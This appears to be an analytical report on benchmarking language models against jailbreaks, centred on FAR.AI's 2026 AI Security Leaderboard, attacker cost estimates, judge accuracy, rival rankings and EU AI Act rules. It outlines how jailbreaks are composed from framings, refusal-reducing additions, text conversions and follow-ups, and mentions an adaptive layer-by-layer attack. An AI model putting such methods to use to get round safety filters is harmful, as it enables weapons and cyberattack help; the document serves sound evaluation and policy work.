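RobustBench's organisers pay for the computing needed to test the models that developers submit, and FAR.AI's team paid for its own queries to commercial models. Covering these costs themselves keeps testers independent but limits how much testing they can do. At the assumed two cents per conversation, FAR.AI's first stage costs $1,200 per model. A large company can easily afford that, but a university group that wants to test 20 models every month would need $24,000 a month.

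Developers can test their own models more cheaply and with better access than outsiders can, but they have a reason to stop looking for weaknesses once the results are good. One solution is for developers to pay for routine and pre-release tests and publish the stored results, while an independent organiser reruns a random sample at its own expense. Rerunning 5% of the attempts costs a twentieth as much as repeating the whole test, and would probably catch a developer who had used a badly weakened attack. This check would not reveal attacks that the developer had never tried, so the organiser also needs money for an adaptive round.

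If developers pay the organiser directly, the fee should not depend on the result, and developers should not be able to choose among several testers after seeing the scores each one gives. A flat fee would be much harder for a student with a new defence to afford than for a large company. Organisers could waive the fee for academic entries or charge by model size, which determines much of the computing cost.

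### When a cheap test does harm

A weak test can be worse than no test if people trust it. Cinà and colleagues warn that a model certified with a poor attack may be easy to fool in practice, exposing its users to risks they think they have avoided. For example, the short PGD test favoured the unstable TRADES model, so a developer who relied on it would have done worse than by choosing at random.

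Suppose developers plan to release 100 models, half of which have a serious weakness. They protect all of them with query limits and human review, which prevent 80% of the harm. The 50 weak models then do as much harm as 10 would without protection. The developers later adopt a cheap test that catches 60% of the weak models. They repair the 30 that fail and, reassured, remove the protections from every model that passes. The 20 weak models that the test missed now do their full harm, which is twice the total before the test.

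If the developers had kept the protections, the same test would have reduced the harm from ten units to four. In this example, removing the protections is safe only if the test catches at least 80% of the weak models, because the protections prevent 80% of the harm. Few cheap tests come with an estimate of the share of weak models they catch.

A cheap attack can therefore justify rejecting a model, or stopping the tests to repair it, but not approving it. A model that passes should go on to the next, more expensive test. If there is no money for that, the report should name the attacks that nobody ran.

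## Public rankings of deployed models, their upkeep and their use in regulation

RobustBench mostly ranks classifiers that researchers built to study robustness. Several organisations now publish security rankings of commercial language models, which have far more users. Companies can consult these rankings when choosing a model, and governments could refer to them in regulations. But testers can reach many of the models only through the developers' services, so they can't see the filters around a model or know when a developer has changed them. The results are therefore hard to check and can soon go out of date.

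### How FAR.AI tested four flagship models

FAR.AI released its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, and screened the jailbreaks in stages to save money. They sent every attack through the companies' APIs, so the results reflect the filters around each model as well as the model itself.

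The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. There are 23 ways of framing a request, 21 additions that make a refusal less likely, 17 ways of converting the text into another form, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. An attack combines one framing with any number of additions, at most one conversion and an optional follow-up. The team adapted most techniques instead of copying them, because it expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks.

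The 1,500 attacks are all static, meaning they are fixed in advance. A program chose 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500, favouring techniques that had worked before and leaving out those likely to fail. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 goals in at least one of the five risk areas.

Half the goals in each area state a harmful purpose openly. The other half are technical requests that state no purpose but have little legitimate use. For these, Timm and colleagues avoided requests that are harmful only because of the stated purpose, such as how to get a gun to shoot a crowd, which is an ordinary question about getting a gun without the purpose. An attack that works on only one kind of goal can score at most 50%, so a universal jailbreak has to work on both.

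The team also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 180 technical requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. No model complied with an openly harmful request. Nearly all the later successes therefore depended on the attacks.

### Universal jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini

The table shows how many attacks were universal jailbreaks.

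| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert-chosen attacks (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Grok and Gemini under random attacks, because the 95% confidence intervals, about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini, do not overlap. But the gap narrows when the attacker is skilled. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini under random selection and only 1.7 times as many under expert selection. A ranking based only on random attacks would make Gemini look safer than it is against an experienced attacker.

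Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, because both methods did best against the same models in the same risk areas. However, both drew on the same 67 techniques, so the comparison couldn't have revealed weaknesses to other techniques.

The totals also combine risk areas with very different results. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. When the team sent biology requests without a jailbreak, the companies' systems blocked between 81% and 100% of them before the model replied. Google's and SpaceXAI's systems blocked no explosives or cyberattack requests at this stage. This suggests the two companies could stop many of the jailbreaks by extending filters they already use. There are other ways to stop jailbreaks, since OpenAI's system blocked few chemical or explosives requests at this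 stage and GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreaks.

FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker who fails with one model will try others, so overall security depends on the weakest model within reach. By that argument, models whose weights anyone can download are among the most important to test, but the leaderboard leaves them out. FAR.AI had tested one of these, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May. According to its *News* page, attacks that required little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of this model to write many of their test goals.

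### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI also puts the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team divided its total spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An actual attacker may need only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost for an attacker who tries candidates in random order. This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The others get a longer test of 103 attempts in all, and the attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is:

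price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

If a share s of the candidates pass the short test, the average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + 95s. The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the number expected to pass both tests. Redundancy is at least 1 and rises when the successful candidates share many techniques.

Suppose an attempt costs ten cents, and 5% of 1,000 candidates pass the short test. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts per candidate on average, which costs about $1.28. If 20 of the 1,000 would pass both tests, the attacker tries about 50 candidates to find one of them and spends $64. With a redundancy of 1.5, the estimate rises to $96.

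The redundancy factor is questionable. If 20 candidates in a pool of 1,000 work, an attacker who picks at random needs the same number of tries, on average, to find one, whether the 20 are alike or different. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop all 20 with one fix if they are alike.

| Risk area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | None found | None found |
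| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

Grok is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini by both methods, but the methods rank the risk areas differently. FAR.AI's announcement lists cyber as Grok's weakest area, at $24 per jailbreak, while in the appendix it is the most expensive of the four areas where the search succeeded. The announcement also states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every area tested. This contradicts the paper, which reports no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

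When the search found nothing, the formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues assume that three candidates in the pool could work, the usual 95% upper limit in such cases. They then state with 95% confidence that an attacker would spend at least $14,200. That figure is a lower limit on the average cost, because a lucky attacker could succeed much sooner. If three in 1,000 candidates worked, someone who tried only 100 would have a 26% chance of finding one.

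The $14,200 limit also seems too uniform. It is the same for all four models, although the formula uses each model's own price per attempt, and it is the same for an attacker who skips the short test and makes 103 attempts with every candidate. Against a model that resists almost every attempt, that attacker should pay about 13 times as much as one who stops after eight. If $14,200 is right for the full test, the limit for an attacker who runs the short test first would be about $1,100.

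FAR.AI's claim that the cost varied by more than a hundredfold needs care because it compares $58, an average from actual spending, with a limit from a model of an attacker. In the appendix, the limit is 69 to 139 times Grok's estimated cost, depending on the risk area. All the figures also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

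### What a result of zero means

FAR.AI's team left out attacks that adapt to the target, although these had worked well in its earlier research. In 2025, its researchers developed an attack that gets past a system's defences one layer at a time. According to the *News* page, it succeeded in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios in which conventional attacks had never worked. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing models with leading developers, Davies reported a 100% success rate across frontier models, though jailbreaks had become much harder to find.

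The zeros for Claude and GPT therefore show that a broad sample of common, fixed attacks failed. This is useful because many real attackers will try these attacks first, but it is little help in predicting whether a skilled team could succeed given several weeks.

The leaderboard probably undercounts universal jailbreaks, because the judge missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in the labelled sample. The undercount could be larger than expected from that rate because of how the team drew the sample.

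For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team drew about half its sample from replies the judge had accepted as successful jailbreaks and half from those it had rejected. Of the 194 accepted replies, 188 (97%) were real jailbreaks, as were 58 of the 206 rejected replies (28%). In a test where the judge rejects most replies, that 28% applies to a much larger group. The table shows what would happen if both percentages stayed the same.

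| Replies the judge accepts | Real success rate | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 23% |
| 25% | 45% | 47% |
| 10% | 35% | 72% |

These figures illustrate the problem but don't estimate the leaderboard's actual error. When attacks are weak, more of the rejected replies are plain refusals, which a judge rarely misclassifies, so the 28% would probably fall. The misses may also be concentrated in a few techniques that produce unusual text, in which case the judge could overlook some universal jailbreaks entirely and count others correctly. To estimate the undercount, the team would have to weight the labelled replies by how common each type was in the full test.

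The sample reveals even less about the models with no universal jailbreaks. It included 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none was a real jailbreak according to the final human labels, so the sample can't show how often the judge misses real jailbreaks on these models. Timm and colleagues argue that judging errors don't affect the comparison between models, but they could compare miss rates only for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok (23.0%).

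It can be hard to judge whether a reply is a jailbreak. Human labellers first counted five GPT-5.5 replies as jailbreaks that the judge had missed. In a second review, people who could see neither those labels nor the judge's verdicts decided that none of the five was a jailbreak.

### Other rankings and their publishers

F5, a security company, updates its Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) every month. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) describes CASI as a measure of how well a model resists common jailbreaks and prompt injections, with higher scores for safer models. A separate score covers attacks on agents that take several steps.

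CASI and FAR.AI's tests rank the same models as strongest and weakest. In F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), Claude Fable 5 has the highest CASI score, 98.01, and Grok 4.5 has the lowest, 45.20. Grok 4.3 had scored 70.28, so the newer version did worse despite being more capable. Using random search, FAR.AI also found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3. The matching results make it less likely that FAR.AI's judge or choice of techniques produced the gap it found between Claude and Grok.

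Gray Swan, another security company, tests more recent models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, they were 5.7% and 6.2%.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions to collect new attacks. In one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models and succeeded 157,308 times. Nearly three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. The hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, still failed on 0.3% of attempts.

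Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces an index that combines four public tests with a new test of common jailbreaks. The index counts both answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones, but gives more weight to the refusals. It leaves out topics such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is often a matter of judgement.

For its leaderboard, Cisco tests each model in its basic configuration without additional guardrails, according to Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*. The scores can help a company that plans to add its own filters, but they can't show how safe a finished product is. Artificial Analysis instead tries to reproduce what an attacker would face. It tests closed models through their developers' services and open-weight models without safety filters, since anyone who runs an open-weight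 model can leave the filters out.

Many of these publishers have a commercial interest in the results. F5, Cisco and Gray Swan sell products for securing AI, and a ranking that shows widespread weaknesses may bring them customers. CASI began at CalypsoAI, a security company that is now part of F5. Gray Swan ranks models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which its *Latest News* lists among the users of its platform.

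FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it has ties to the AI industry. Gleave states in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that FAR.AI tests models before release for many leading developers. It has also received money from a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. These ties don't show that any ranking is biased, but readers should know which developers pay or work with the people who rank them.

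### Why GPT-5.5 did well in one ranking and badly in another

FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June and found no universal jailbreak. That result could be consistent with the model's CASI score of 65.35 in F5 Labs' June edition, almost 30 points below the leader.

The 75% threshold may be part of the explanation. If each of FAR.AI's attacks worked on 40% of the goals, the model would have no universal jailbreaks, but an index based on average success would show a serious weakness. The goals also differ. FAR.AI's all concern weapons or cyberattacks, the areas where developers have invested most in safeguards, while CASI counts harmful or policy-violating replies more generally.

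The CASI test also appears to have changed. The table shows scores for five models over four months. GPT-5.5 was not in the published top ten in May or August.

| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
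| GPT-5.5 | – | 65.35 | 78.47 | – |

Qwen3.5-397B has public weights, which don't change after release, but its F5 score fell by almost 15 points in June and recovered by August. The scores of two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model also fell in June and recovered by August. Three companies are unlikely to have weakened and then repaired their models in the same months. A change in F5's attacks, scoring or test settings is a much better explanation.

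F5 Labs nevertheless described the June results as a steep decline by the Qwen models, and GPT-5.5's 13-point rise in July as a dramatic improvement. Some of that rise may be real, since Qwen3.5-397B gained only 3.6 points that month and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about one point. But readers can't tell from the scores alone how much of a change comes from the model and how much from the test. Organisers could make this clearer by running the old and new versions on the same models whenever they change a test.

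### Keeping a ranking up to date

A ranking of deployed models needs new attacks because developers learn to stop the old ones, and scores on a fixed set would slowly rise until they could no longer separate the best models. But adding or removing attacks changes what the score measures. Suppose a model stops 90 of 100 attacks. The organisers retire 50 that it stops and add 50 new ones, of which it stops 30. Its score falls from 90% to 70%, although the model hasn't changed.

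FAR.AI's leaderboard has already reached that point for its strongest models. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The July test could not show such an improvement because it found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues plan to revise their methods over time, and attacks that adapt to the target would be the most useful addition.

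Models can also change under the same name. The nonprofit SecureBio regularly repeats a test of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, without trying to jailbreak the model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports several large changes:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74%, mostly because a filter had begun to block them before they reached the model.
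- Grok 4.7's refusals fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month.
- Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones.

Claude Fable 5 changed even more abruptly. According to F5 Labs, Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 and soon suspended it for 18 days, after Amazon researchers described a way to make it write code for exploiting software flaws. The model returned on 1 July with a retrained filter. FAR.AI tested it two weeks later, so FAR.AI's result applies only to the revised system. A ranking therefore needs to give a test date as well as a model name for every result.

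Even dated results can be wrong. In F5 Labs' online archive, the CASI tables for February and April 2026 list the same ten models with the same scores. At least one table must be a mistake, and anyone who compared them to measure progress would see no change.

### Public and private tests

If organisers publish their test prompts, anyone can repeat the test and look for prompts with harmless goals or for judging errors. This is how Chouldechova and colleagues found unsuitable prompts in an earlier jailbreak comparison. But developers can also train a model to refuse the published prompts, which raises its score even if it remains vulnerable to slightly different ones.

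Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but outsiders then have to trust the company's choice of prompts and its judging. Each test of a hosted model also weakens that privacy, because the model's developer receives every prompt and could save it. Organisers can limit this exposure by using new items in each round, and they can publish the old ones so that outsiders can at least check past results.

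As a compromise, FAR.AI publishes the general types of technique and the rules for combining them, but not the exact attacks. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so it can draw a new sample for every round. Developers can still train against the 67 techniques, and FAR.AI wants them to. But they may become good at stopping these techniques and no better at stopping others, so FAR.AI will also need some techniques that developers haven't seen. According to its announcement, it held some attacks back.

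### Telling developers before publication

Before releasing the leaderboard, Timm and colleagues gave the companies an unredacted version of the paper so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. The public version omits details that would help attackers, but governments, AI safety institutes and established security researchers can ask for the full version.

Disclosing attacks early protects users, but it can distort the ranking if testers reuse those attacks. A developer might block the reported prompts without fixing the underlying weakness, and the model would then do better on the next test even though attackers could easily get around the block. Testers should therefore repeat the reported attacks to confirm the repair and use new ones for the score.

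Reporting jailbreaks is still harder than reporting ordinary software flaws. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and is one of the leaderboard's researchers, writes that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report them. Even when an established organisation reports a jailbreak, the developer may dispute how serious it is, set its own timetable for a fix and not promise to act.

An agreed severity scale could settle some of these disputes. Anthropic published an early draft of one when it brought back Claude Fable 5. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. The ratings depend on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

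Rankings could also use a severity scale. FAR.AI's total counts a jailbreak once, whether it works in one risk area or four and regardless of how much harm the replies would enable. A severity scale would help readers tell a model with many minor weaknesses from one with a few very dangerous ones.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Developers must design these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

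The article requires the European Commission to work with specialist bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It doesn't specify any attacks, perturbation budget or minimum score. A separate article requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which the developer tested it.

FAR.AI's leaderboard is more relevant to Article 55 of the Act, which applies to developers of general-purpose models that could pose risks across society. Since August 2025, these developers have had to evaluate such models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model still has to meet Article 15 for the tool itself. A good jailbreak score for the model wouldn't show, for instance, whether an applicant could manipulate the tool by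 hiding instructions in a CV.

The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because technical standards were not ready. The latest consolidated text shows whether the original dates still apply.

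The standards matter because they can define "appropriate" in testable terms. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing them and missed the original deadline of April 2025. Once the EU has formally listed a standard, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement. If a standard named the attacks a developer must run but set no pass mark, two developers could follow it and still accept very different levels of risk.

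### The MLCommons benchmark and FAR.AI's minimum standard

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has a test that could serve as a common test for jailbreaks. Testers grade a system's replies to harmful prompts with and without jailbreaks, and the difference in the share of safe replies is the system's "Resilience Gap". If 95% of replies are safe under normal conditions and 75% are safe under attack, the gap is 20 percentage points. The benchmark covers text prompts and combinations of text and images. MLCommons reports that all 39 models tested did worse under attack.

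The gap can mislead readers who see it alone. A system that falls from 60% to 55% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95% to 85%, but it gives far more unsafe replies both with and without an attack. A regulator would also need the score under attack.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* isn't ready to help buyers choose a system, because it gives results without naming the systems tested. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed version 0.5 as a draft.

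FAR.AI proposes its own minimum standard, under which no listed technique, or combination that an attacker could readily find, should reliably get a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments require the AI systems they buy to meet this standard. FAR.AI may also influence European rules more directly. In February 2026, the Commission's AI Office chose it to lead a group of organisations that will supply benchmarks and model assessments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

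Under a purchasing rule based on this standard, a government could easily justify rejecting a model that fails, because other companies already stop the same attacks. Passing is much weaker evidence of security, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. If large contracts depended on passing, developers would also have a strong reason to train against the 67 techniques and little reason to address others. A government that adopted the rule would therefore need to pay for new attacks to be added regularly and for an adaptive test by someone the developer didn't choose.
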